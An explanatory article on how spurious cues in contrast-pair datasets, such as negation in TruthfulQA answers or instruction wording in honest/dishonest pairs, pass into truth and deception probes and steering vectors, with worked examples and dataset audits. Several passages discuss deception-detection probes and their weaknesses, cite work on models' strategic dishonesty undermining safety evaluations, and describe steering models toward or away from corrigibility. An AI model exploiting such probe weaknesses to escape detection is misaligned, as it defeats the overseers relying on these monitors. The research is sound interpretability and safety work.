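# How flaws in contrast-pair datasets carry over into probes and steering vectors

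## What are contrast pairs, probes and steering vectors?

A contrast pair is two texts that should differ in only one respect, such as a true and a false version of the same sentence. Researchers run many pairs through a language model and look for where the difference appears in its internal calculations. They use what they find to build a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether a text is true, and a *steering vector*, an adjustment to those numbers that changes what the model writes. People have applied the method to truth, honesty, harmfulness, flattery and sentiment, and it extends to any concept for which they can collect contrasting texts.

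Researchers look inside a model because its output can be wrong even when its internal numbers hold better information. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They reported a 40% gap between the accuracy of the model's own answers and that of a classifier that used the model's internals to sort true answers from false ones. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, which would get half the cases right by guessing, but the gap is large.

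A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each prediction through a series of *layers*, which run one after another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has 32. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer takes in the list, computes an update and adds it to the list. An *activation* is this list at one layer and one token. We can treat an activation as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the difference between two activations as a direction in that space.

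A *linear probe* has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get a score, which might be high for true statements and low for false ones. A steering vector is also a list of numbers, the same length as the activation. Researchers add it to the activation while the model is running, which changes the numbers that later layers compute with. The model's weights don't change.

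Papers report a probe's performance either as accuracy, the share of texts that fall on the right side of some cut-off, or as AUROC, which needs no cut-off. For a truth probe, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. A value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, which it can only do if its score tracks a real property of the texts that is negatively correlated with the label.

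### One pair about a city, step by step

The cleanest worked case comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They took a list of world cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and generated two statements for each from one template. For Baghdad, such a pair looks like this:

- The city of Baghdad is in Iraq. (true)
- The city of Baghdad is in China. (false)

They drew the false countries at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, the ending "China" alone would have hinted at a sentence's label. The next steps are as follows.

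1. Feed each statement to the model on its own. Nobody asks the model whether the statement is true; it only processes the sentence.
2. Record one activation per statement. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 and the full stop at the end. They had a reason for this odd-looking choice of token. When they copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, the last word and the full stop were among the few places where the copy pushed the model's answer towards TRUE, so information about the whole sentence seems to collect there.
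3. Average the activations of all the true statements (call the result μ⁺) and of all the false ones (μ⁻).
4. Subtract: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. This is the mean difference, or in Marks and Tegmark's term the mass-mean direction.
5. To score a new statement, record its activation at the same layer and token, multiply it with θ number by number, and add up the products. If the data are centred on their overall average, a positive sum means "true" and a negative one "false".
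6. To push the model, add θ to the activations of a false statement, or subtract it from those of a true one, and let the model carry on.

In the last step, they tested the vector from the city statements on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The prompt gave two labelled examples and then a third statement for the model to mark TRUE or FALSE. They measured the vector's effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the vector scored 0.77 when they added it, and 0.90 when they subtracted it to turn true into false. A direction found from the same city statements by logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe, scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two directions worked about equally well as probes for classifying the Spanish statements.

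So a direction that works well as a probe can work poorly for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found a similar difference in newer models, where the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

### Strict pairs and separately collected sets

The Baghdad pair is a strict pair, meaning one text in two versions. Subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what the sentences have in common, such as the city and the template. The difference between Iraq and China remains, along with the difference between true and false, so the results must be averaged over many cities to cancel out the countries. Strict pairs can also be used without averaging. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) computes a separate truth vector for each statement by subtracting the activations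 of two prompts, one with an instruction to support the statement and one with an instruction to refute it.

Many datasets have no such pairs. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews, with no negative version of each positive review. Work on harmfulness may take harmful requests from one source and ordinary requests from another. A direction can still be computed, since that takes only two averages. But without pairs, differences in topic, length or tone cancel out only if the two collections happen to match on them. As Sadeghi and Becker note, the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues (2024) is also a mean difference, between requests a model refuses and ordinary ones. It can therefore also reflect any other average difference between the two sets.

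### Which data fed which tools

TruthfulQA falls between the two types, because the question stays the same but the answers can differ in every word. Each question comes with about three true and four false answers, and Li and colleagues turned these into 5,918 question-and-answer texts, each labelled true or false. They took activations from *attention heads*, parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, and trained one probe for each head. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy.

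Their steering method, inference-time intervention, builds on those probes. It selects the heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model writes, shifts each head's output along the mean difference between true and false answers. The choice of heads and the direction of the shift therefore both came from TruthfulQA, which was also the main test. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with extra training on instructions, the score for answers that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues kept the test questions separate from those used to find the directions. They saw smaller gains on other datasets, for example from 46.6% to 51.3% on a set of real Google queries.

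Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built their honesty pairs differently in *Representation Engineering*, a broad programme for reading and controlling concepts through activations. They took true statements from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) and added an instruction to be honest in one version and dishonest in the other, leaving the statement unchanged. They then extracted the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, roughly the direction along which those differences vary most, and called it a reading vector. On new examples, this vector distinguished the two instructions more than 90% of the time.

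They then summed the vector's scores over the middle 20 layers to make a lie detector. They also used the vector for steering, adding it to the activations or subtracting it to make a model give the right or the wrong answer about the world's highest mountain. Steering with a reading vector raised the 13B LLaMA-2 chat model from 35.9% to 42.4% on TruthfulQA, but that vector came from other texts, which combined generic instructions from the Alpaca training set with a request for a truthful or an untruthful answer.

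Researchers later used the honest/dishonest pairs to train deception probes. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) and uses 306 pairs from Zou and colleagues. In one example, the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" is followed by a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which is labeled "dishonest" although it is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the same construction but, as a precaution, also withholds the last five tokens of each response from the classifier. In one case, the classifier's input ends at "The blue whale is the", before the word that determines whether the claim is true.

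Other researchers also reused the city statements. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) combines material from Marks and Tegmark with other templated facts, following the lie-detection work of Bürger and colleagues (2024). It puts a truthful, neutral or deceptive instruction before each statement and trains probes to predict whether the model will output "True" or "False". Because of reuse on this scale, probes now differ mainly in their training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and described the comparison as mainly one of training data.

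Contrastive activation addition comes closest to using minimal pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) started from multiple-choice questions with two options. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter A and the other in B, where one letter stands for the behaviour under study. They averaged the differences between the two copies' activations at the final letter and added the result to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt. Most of the questions came from Anthropic's published evaluation sets, but GPT-4 wrote the ones for hallucination and refusal.

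The effects varied widely between behaviours. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (readiness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it. Panickssery and colleagues also used the vectors to read the model's activations, comparing the two token by token. In an answer about cake, the vector for preferring small early rewards aligned with the activations at the words "just a small one now".

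Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, treat these methods as different formulas applied to one kind of data. Contrastive activation addition takes the mean of the paired differences, representation engineering takes their first principal component, and inference-time intervention takes the weights of a trained classifier. The last description fits only a variant of inference-time intervention. When Li and colleagues tested that method, the classifier weights scored 34.8% and the mean difference 42.3%, so they used the mean difference afterwards. This correction matters for ranking the methods, but it matters less for understanding where the vectors come from, because every formula computes the vector from texts that somebody has already chosen.

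A formula that compares two labelled groups can pick up any difference between them, intended or not. For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A direction for "true" might therefore in principle be a direction for "likely", so they added datasets that separate truth from probability. In the multiple-choice pairs, the activations always separate by answer letter, and this difference averages out only if A and B stand for the behaviour equally often.

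Pairs of instructions are harder to clean up. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, is enough to predict the label in the training data of several lie detectors. A probe can then score perfectly by recognising the prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes the problem as "an inherent limitation of all contrastive deception datasets", since a classifier can learn any change in style that the prompt causes and learn nothing about deception.

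## How does a flaw in the pairs reach both the probe and the steering vector?

The texts and the formula used to compute a direction both affect how much of an unwanted difference ends up in it. We can work this out by hand using a small model with two numbers per activation.

### One concept and one cue

Suppose that every activation has the form

h = c·y + s·u + noise

Here y is the label, +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The variable u is a *spurious cue*, a property of the text that isn't the concept but may correlate with it in a particular dataset. For example, u could be +1 for a long sentence and −1 for a short one. The vectors c and s give the direction and size of the shifts that the concept and the cue produce in the activation. The noise is random, averages zero and is independent of y and u. In a real model the two effects might interact instead of adding up, but the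 cue causes problems even when they only add.

Let ρ be the correlation between y and u in a dataset with equal numbers of true and false texts and equal numbers of long and short ones. At ρ = 0, long texts are equally common in both classes. At ρ = 0.5, the cue matches the label in three out of four texts, and at ρ = 1 it matches in all of them.

The mean difference now takes two lines. Among the true texts, y is always +1 and u averages ρ, so the average activation is c + ρs. Among the false texts it is −c − ρs. Subtracting gives

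mean difference = 2(c + ρs)

The cue's share depends on ρ multiplied by the length of s, so a weakly correlated cue can do as much damage as a strongly correlated one if its s is longer. The number of texts doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting ten times as many in the same way gives a more precise estimate of the same contaminated direction.

Now let c = (1, 0) and s = (0, 3), with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The cue is three times as strong as the concept, which is plausible. In the multiple-choice data of Panickssery and colleagues, the answer letter always separates the activations, but the behaviour separates them only from about a third of the way through the layers.

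At ρ = 0.5, the mean difference is (2, 3). A true text with the cue that usually goes with false texts has y = +1 and u = −1. Without noise, its activation is (1, −3) and its score is 2 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −7, so the probe labels it false.

### What a trained probe can do about the cue

A probe can do better if it accounts for how much the activations vary among texts with the same label. The classical method, the *Fisher discriminant*, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ, a table of how much each number varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. The resulting direction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). As Sadeghi and Becker explain, it maximizes the variance of the score between classes relative to its variance within them.

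In the example, the two numbers vary independently within each class, so multiplying by the inverse means dividing each entry of the mean difference by its variance. The first number varies only through noise, with variance 1. The second also varies because a quarter of the true texts have the "wrong" cue. Within a class, u has variance 1 − ρ² = 0.75. The cue has strength 3, so it contributes 3² × 0.75 = 6.75, and noise adds 1, for a total of 7.75. The discriminant is therefore (2/1, 3/7.75), or about (2, 0.39). It gives the awkward text a score of 2 − 1.16 = 0.84 and correctly labels it true.

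The exceptions in the dataset, short true sentences and long false ones, made this correction possible. They spread each class out along the cue's direction, and the discriminant gives less weight to directions in which the classes are spread out.

Logistic regression, which adjusts its weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, gives a similar result. For two bell-shaped classes with the same covariance, and with unlimited data, it finds the same direction as the discriminant. The classes at ρ = 0.5 aren't bell-shaped, since each consists of two clumps, but a rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. A cue that matches the label three times out of four changes the odds by a factor of three, or about 1.1 in the log-odds that logistic regression uses. Dividing by the cue's strength of 3 gives a weight of roughly a third, compared with about 2 for the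 concept.

The correction disappears at ρ = 1, where the mean difference is (2, 6). No true text has the wrong cue, so only noise varies within each class, and both variances equal 1. Dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the discriminant is also (2, 6). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that the two directions align when both classes have the same spherical covariance (equal variance in every direction). Logistic regression also gives (2, 6), and all three methods give the awkward text a score of −16.

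The table shows how well these directions would perform on large numbers of texts with noise, first on new texts where the cue correlates with the label as it did in the training data, and then on texts where the cue is unrelated to the label.

| Training data | Method | Direction | Score of (1, −3) | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, unrelated cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | mean difference | (2, 3) | −7 | 76% | 51% |
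| ρ = 0.5 | discriminant | (2, 0.39) | 0.84 | 87% | 80% |
| ρ = 1 | either | (2, 6) | −16 | 99.9% | 50% |

A probe that used only the concept, with direction (1, 0), would score 84% in both columns. The discriminant scores higher than this in the first column because the cue is informative there, but its reliance on the cue makes it score lower in the second. The worst dataset produces the best score on held-out texts of its own kind, yet its direction is no better than guessing once the correlation is gone.

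A better classifier wouldn't help at ρ = 1, because u always equals y and the model becomes h = (c + s)·y + noise. A single concept along (1, 3), with no cue, would produce exactly the same activations. Telling the two cases apart requires either texts in which the cue and the label differ or knowledge from outside the dataset. A trained probe can discount a cue only if that cue varies within each class.

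Comparing the mean difference with the trained probe does not reliably reveal contamination, because the two directions can coincide whether the data is clean or contaminated. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound of 1/κ on their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance along any direction. In the example at ρ = 0.5, κ is 7.75, so the bound is 0.13, and the actual cosine is 0.70. At ρ = 1, where the data is dirtiest, κ is 1 and the directions coincide. They also coincide at ρ = 0, where the data is cleanest, because the cue has vanished from both and both are (2, 0).

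### Why real probes correct less than the formula suggests

The discriminant in the example uses the exact covariance. Researchers have to estimate it, usually from fewer texts than an activation has dimensions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. The standard fix is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting. Sadeghi and Becker vary λ to produce a family of directions. The covariance has its full effect when λ is small, and the direction turns towards the mean difference as λ grows.

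It also turns back towards the cue. In the example at ρ = 0.5, any λ above about 0.93 makes the discriminant misclassify (1, −3) again. Setting λ to the average within-class variance (4.4 here) gives a direction of about (2, 1.33) and a score of −2. Sadeghi and Becker's probes performed best near that setting on held-out texts from their own datasets. We can't infer from a two-number example how much of a cue their probes retained, because a real activation has thousands of directions and λ affects each one differently. Still, there is no reason to expect that tuning λ on texts with the same flaw will find the value that removes the flaw's effect.

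Im and Li show that if a logistic probe's weights start at zero, the first training step moves them exactly along the mean difference. Only later steps can reduce the cue's share, so a probe whose training stops early may keep more of it.

When there are fewer texts than dimensions and a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the *maximum-margin* direction as training continues. This is the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Such a probe can fit the few training texts with a reversed cue by using noise specific to those texts. The cue may then keep more weight than it would with unlimited data, even though the dataset contained the exceptions needed to correct it.

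### What the steering vector moves

A typical false text with the matching cue is at (−1, −3). Adding the mean difference from the dataset with ρ = 0.5 moves it to (1, 0), so the concept moves all the way from false to true and the cue moves halfway from "short" to "long". Adding the mean difference from the dataset with ρ = 1 moves the text to (1, 3), so both switch completely. In general, the mean difference moves the concept by the full gap between false and true, and the cue by a fraction ρ of the gap between "short" and "long".

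Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector, and the proof holds with or without a cue. They look for the single shift v that minimizes the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², the squared distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻). When the positive partners have the cue as well as the concept, a shift that left out the cue would have a larger average error, so the optimal v includes both. The theorem therefore shows that the mean difference reproduces the contrast in the dataset, including any flaws in it.

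Steering with the discriminant instead works better in the example, where (2, 0.39) moves the concept just as far and barely changes the cue, but this advantage depends on the concept and the cue being perpendicular. If the cue's direction is (1, 3), it overlaps with the concept. With a clean dataset (ρ = 0), the mean difference is then (2, 0), which lies exactly along the concept direction, while the discriminant is proportional to (2, −0.6). The negative weight helps when reading the concept, because it cancels most of what the cue adds to the first number. When used for steering, however, (2, −0.6) equals 2.2 times the concept direction minus 0.2 times the cue direction, so it shifts the text slightly towards the opposite cue.

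The discriminant is a filter for reading the concept, whereas the mean difference shows how the activations change between the classes. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the discriminant by the overall covariance of the activations gives a multiple of the mean difference. In the first example, this turns the relatively clean (2, 0.39) back into (2, 3), which restores the cue. In experiments, too, steering has tended to work best with vectors closer to the mean difference than to the discriminant.

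### What pairing cancels

So far, the texts could have come from anywhere. Suppose now that they come in pairs and that each activation has an extra term t for the topic, which both members share. Subtracting the false member from the true one gives

h⁺ − h⁻ = 2c + s(u⁺ − u⁻) + noise

Subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes the topic, whatever it is. It also removes the cue if the cue is the same in both members. If the cue changes with the label, it remains in the difference as 2s.

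Pairing helps mainly because a researcher who writes two versions of each text ensures that every topic appears equally often on both sides. The subtraction itself contributes little. The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages, so swapping partners at random leaves the mean difference unchanged. Zhang (2026) makes the same distinction in *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, a note on statistics for laboratory screening, where pairing doesn't affect the difference in means and enters only through a covariance term.

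This balance helps even when there is no systematic bias. Suppose a researcher draws 50 true and 50 false texts separately, and the cue has no real connection with the label. By chance, ρ will typically be about 0.1 above or below zero. With the cue in the example, this adds or subtracts about 0.6 in the second number of the mean difference, compared with 2 for the concept. This error is exactly zero when the members of each pair share the cue.

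Zhang also derives a discriminant for paired data, which uses the covariance of the differences in place of the within-class covariance. If the dataset with ρ = 0.5 is made of pairs, half in which the cue changes with the label and half in which both members have the same cue, the paired discriminant is about (2, 0.55). It labels (1, −3) correctly but puts slightly more weight on the cue than the ordinary discriminant did. The correction again depends on variation in the cue. If the cue changed with the label in every pair, the paired discriminant would also be (2, 6).

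Panickssery and colleagues argue that keeping the rest of the prompt constant isolates the target behaviour "while canceling out other confounding variables". This is right for the question, which is the same in both copies, but the answer letter differs between them and can cancel only across a balanced dataset. The argument also assumes that the parts of an activation add together, as they do in the model here. If a question changes the effect of the answer, some of the question's effect remains after subtraction.

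In the pairs with honest and dishonest instructions, the statement's topic, length and truth all cancel, but the wording of the instruction changes with the label in every pair (ρ = 1). Strict pairing tends to push properties to one of these two extremes. A property that both members always share has no correlation with the label, and one that always changes with the label has a perfect correlation. In separately collected texts, many properties are only partly correlated with the label, so a trained probe can learn from the exceptions. A paired dataset can therefore have far fewer cues than an unpaired one, but the cues that remain can be impossible to remove by training.

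### Principal components and the largest variation

Principal component analysis, which Zou and colleagues use to get their reading vectors, passes on a cue differently. In its standard form, it subtracts the average of the paired differences before finding the direction of greatest variation.

In the earlier dataset, where the cue changes with the label in half the pairs, the differences are (2, 6) in those pairs and (2, 0) in the others, apart from noise. The concept contributes 2 to every difference, and only the cue's contribution varies. Subtracting the average, (2, 3), therefore removes the concept completely. The remaining variance is 2 in the first number, all of it noise, and 11 in the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which contains only the cue. The mean difference from the same pairs contains the concept as well as the cue.

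Im and Li point out that the ideal case for steering is when every pair has the same difference, because a single shift then turns every negative activation into its positive partner. The mean difference equals that shift. But subtracting the average difference from each pair's difference leaves only zeros, so the principal component, which is the direction of greatest variation, is undefined. With a little noise spread evenly in all directions, the component exists but points in an arbitrary direction.

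That objection doesn't apply to every version of the method. For functions such as honesty, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every second difference before the analysis. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reverses half the differences, using 4,000 pairs of slow and fast reasoning. The average difference is then close to zero, so subtracting it removes almost nothing, and a difference that all pairs share becomes the main source of variation. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researchers then flip it if necessary to make it point from slow to fast.

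Reversing signs recovers the concept but doesn't remove the cue. For the mixed pairs above, it gives a direction of about (2, 5.4), which contains more of the cue than the mean difference, (2, 3). Variance depends on squared differences, so pairs with a large cue difference have a disproportionate effect on the direction. Zou and colleagues normalize each difference first, which limits this effect.

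For concepts, Zou and colleagues often pair texts at random and find the direction without labels, then use labels to choose its sign. A cue can then determine the direction even if it is uncorrelated with the label. In the example at ρ = 0, the activations have a variance of 2 in the first number and 10 in the second. Differences between random texts vary in the same proportions, so the first component is again (0, 1). Testing the resulting probe against the labels would at least expose this failure, because the probe would perform at chance. Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often work well enough, but that results can improve when the two texts are similar in everything except the concept.

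Im and Li found what looks like a real instance in the multiple-choice questions about corrigibility. In a Llama 2 chat model, the positive and negative activations differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component of the differences. Steering with that component gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 64%, while steering with the mean difference gave it 86%. They attribute the gap to a mismatch between the direction of greatest variance and the direction of the behaviour.

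The answer letter is a likely source of that variance. If the corrigible option is A in some pairs and B in others, the direction of the letter's contribution flips between them, so it cancels in the mean and dominates the variation. Im and Li's formula doesn't include the sign reversal, so their comparison is somewhat unfair to Zou and colleagues' method. But if the letter has a larger effect than the behaviour, reversing signs would still leave the letter as the first component.

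## Can the true/false label be guessed from the wording alone?

Training a classifier on a dataset's texts alone, without any language model's activations, can reveal spurious cues. If this *wording-only baseline* predicts the label well, a probe trained on the same texts could also score well without picking up anything about truth. Two 2026 audits of datasets used for many truth probes found strong cues in TruthfulQA and in two of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but few in most of the others.

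The method comes from research on natural language inference, where a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, and fell into habits, such as using certain words whenever they had to contradict a premise. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone and got 67% right, even though the correct label depends on the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, reached 70.1% with a stronger model, compared with 88.3% for a version given both sentences. They point out that people who check examples one at a time can't catch such habits, because the pattern appears only across the whole dataset.

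### Six surface features of TruthfulQA answers

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a similar weakness. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed that a small classifier could do well without seeing the questions, by tricks such as picking the odd one out. The benchmark's creators then released a version with one true and one false answer per question, so neither answer is the odd one out.

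Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited this newer version. They ignored the questions and described each of the 1,580 answers (790 pairs) by six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "may" or "usually", relative to its length
- how many words it has
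- the average length of its words
- its type-token ratio, meaning the number of different words divided by the total number of words

They trained a logistic regression on these numbers and tested it on answers it hadn't seen, keeping both answers to each question together in either the training set or the test set. It classified 68.9% of the test answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

Most of this comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, versus 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. When Namjoo and colleagues removed both negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. Removing the hedging feature lowered it only to 0.707, and removing the three features for length and word variety lowered it to 0.674.

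The correlation between truth and an opening negation, written ρ as in the previous section, is about 0.26. Many examples don't fit this pattern, so a trained probe can partly discount the negation, but the mean difference can't.

Negation may not be a flaw here, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often that nothing happens, as with swallowing watermelon seeds. Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but argue that answers in a general test of truthfulness shouldn't be so easy to guess from style. The objection is stronger for a probe, because a direction that represents "this sentence denies something" would do well on TruthfulQA but fail on any subject where the true statements are affirmative.

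The same six features predicted the label even better on two benchmarks of *hallucination*, where a model made up the false answers. On HaluEval QA they reached an AUROC of 0.973, because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the features for length and word variety, the AUROC fell to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same flaw, since 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval QA. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, the six features reached 0.821, and word count alone 0.710.

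Other benchmarks had weaker cues, with AUROCs of 0.641 on MultiNLI, 0.591 on SNLI, 0.578 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, 0.525 on BoolQ and 0.509 on PIQA. Accuracy would have been misleading in some cases. On OpenBookQA the classifier was right 75% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.542. Three quarters of the options are wrong, so calling every option wrong would be just as accurate.

Researchers train probes on these same texts. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for example, trains linear probes for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, HaluEval QA and FEVER. A high score on HaluEval QA is weak evidence that such a probe detects truthfulness, because six surface features alone score 0.973 on that dataset.

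### Removing the pairs that give the label away

Namjoo and colleagues also developed a procedure, Audit-Prune, that removes pairs until the six features no longer predict much. It works as follows.

1. Fit the six-feature classifier to all the pairs.
2. For each pair, calculate how far the true answer differs from the false one on each feature, in standard deviations. Keep only the differences that point the same way as the dataset's average difference. Multiply each by the size of the classifier's weight for that feature, and add up the results.
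3. Remove the pair with the highest total, refit the classifier and recalculate all the totals. Repeat until the AUROC is at or below a chosen limit.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUROC over the limit.

With a limit of 0.53, the procedure kept 476 of the 790 pairs, 89 of which it had removed and then restored. The classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2% and its AUROC to 0.528, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.503 to 0.557. Refitting after each removal was necessary. When Namjoo and colleagues instead ranked the pairs once and removed them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583.

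Cleaning changed the mix of topics. It kept 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 6 of 22 about superstitions, but 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions. This is expected if the cue comes partly from the subject, since the true answer to a question about a superstition tends to be a denial. The ranking of 14 language models on the cleaned set still correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full benchmark, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

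The 0.528 was computed with the same six features that guided the pruning, so it doesn't show how well a classifier using other features could guess the labels. A comparison with AFLite has the same problem. AFLite is an older method that removes the pairs that classifiers label most easily from *sentence embeddings* (lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text). At 476 pairs, it left an AUROC of 0.603 on the six-feature measure, but only Audit-Prune had optimized that measure directly.

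When length is the main problem, the fix can be simpler. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) keeps equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every length, which lowers the AUROC for predicting the label from length alone to exactly 0.500, or chance. This leaves only 1,108 answers.

### Probes tested on reversed cues

A wording-only baseline can show that certain cues predict the label, but not whether a probe relies on them. To test that, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions about misconceptions, with the styles of the true and false answers reversed. The true answers are short and affirmative, such as "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets." The false answers are longer, contain one hedge and open with a negation, but still assert the myth. The false answer paired with that example begins "Nothing cleanses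 accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

They also made a "natural" set of 131 factual questions, for which they told the model to ignore style. Another model checked the answers in both sets, and then the researchers checked them.

They trained nine linear classifiers on TruthfulQA, including six probes, which were trained on language model activations. Each classifier had to score the true answer in a pair higher than the false one, so random guessing would get 50%. The table compares training on all 790 pairs with training on the cleaned set of 476, for five of the probes and the six-feature classifier.

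| Classifier | Reversed cues, full training set | Reversed cues, cleaned | Natural, full | Natural, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
| Six features only | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

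The Llama probe trained on the full set rated the false answer above the true one in almost three quarters of the reversed pairs. The test may account for some of this, because its false answers are oddly worded and its questions target things that models tend to get wrong. But the probe must also have learned part of this tendency from the pairs that Audit-Prune removed, since training without them raised the score by 18 points on the same model and test questions. The smaller training set doesn't explain the rise, because random subsets of 476 pairs gave an average score of 24.2%.

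Five of the nine classifiers showed statistically significant improvement, while the Qwen models hardly changed. So how much a probe relies on the cues depends on the model as well as the dataset. Namjoo and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over all the words of an answer. This may preserve word choice better than reading a single token in a middle layer, as a typical truth probe does, so such a probe might rely on these cues less.

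On the natural set, the six-feature classifier trained on the cleaned pairs scored 67.9% (bottom row), higher than any of the nine other classifiers trained on the same pairs. Style still often revealed the answer, even though the model that wrote the answers was told to ignore style. Scores of 60% to 67% on these questions are therefore poor evidence that a probe detects truth.

### Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements

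Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran a similar audit on Marks and Tegmark's datasets, which include the city statements. Garg's baseline uses many more features, which are all the short sequences of words or letters (*n-grams*) in a statement. Garg trained several kinds of classifier on these features, chose the one that did best on held-out training statements, and scored it once on the test statements.

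The baseline's accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.56 on seven of the eleven datasets, where guessing gives about 0.50. It scored 0.46 on the city statements, so Marks and Tegmark's careful choice of false countries seems to have worked. It did somewhat better on Spanish translations (0.65) and common claims (0.62). But it reached 0.99 on larger_than and 0.97 on smaller_than, which compare numbers written out as words.

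These two datasets are unusual because the wording of a comparison determines whether it is true. If all the numbers lie between fifty-one and ninety-nine, a statement ending in "is larger than fifty-three" is almost certain to be true, and a classifier can learn this from examples without any general notion of truth. A probe might learn the same thing and score well on larger_than because it had learned which number is bigger.

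Testing on another dataset distinguishes these possibilities better, because word patterns from one subject usually don't help with another. Garg trained the baseline on one dataset, tested it on a second, and compared the results with the published accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probes on two sizes of LLaMA-2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
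| larger_than and smaller_than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| larger_than | smaller_than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The first two rows are the best evidence in either audit that a probe can detect more than wording. Nothing in the phrasing of number comparisons helps label statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the baseline does no better than chance, while the probes are right 97% of the time.

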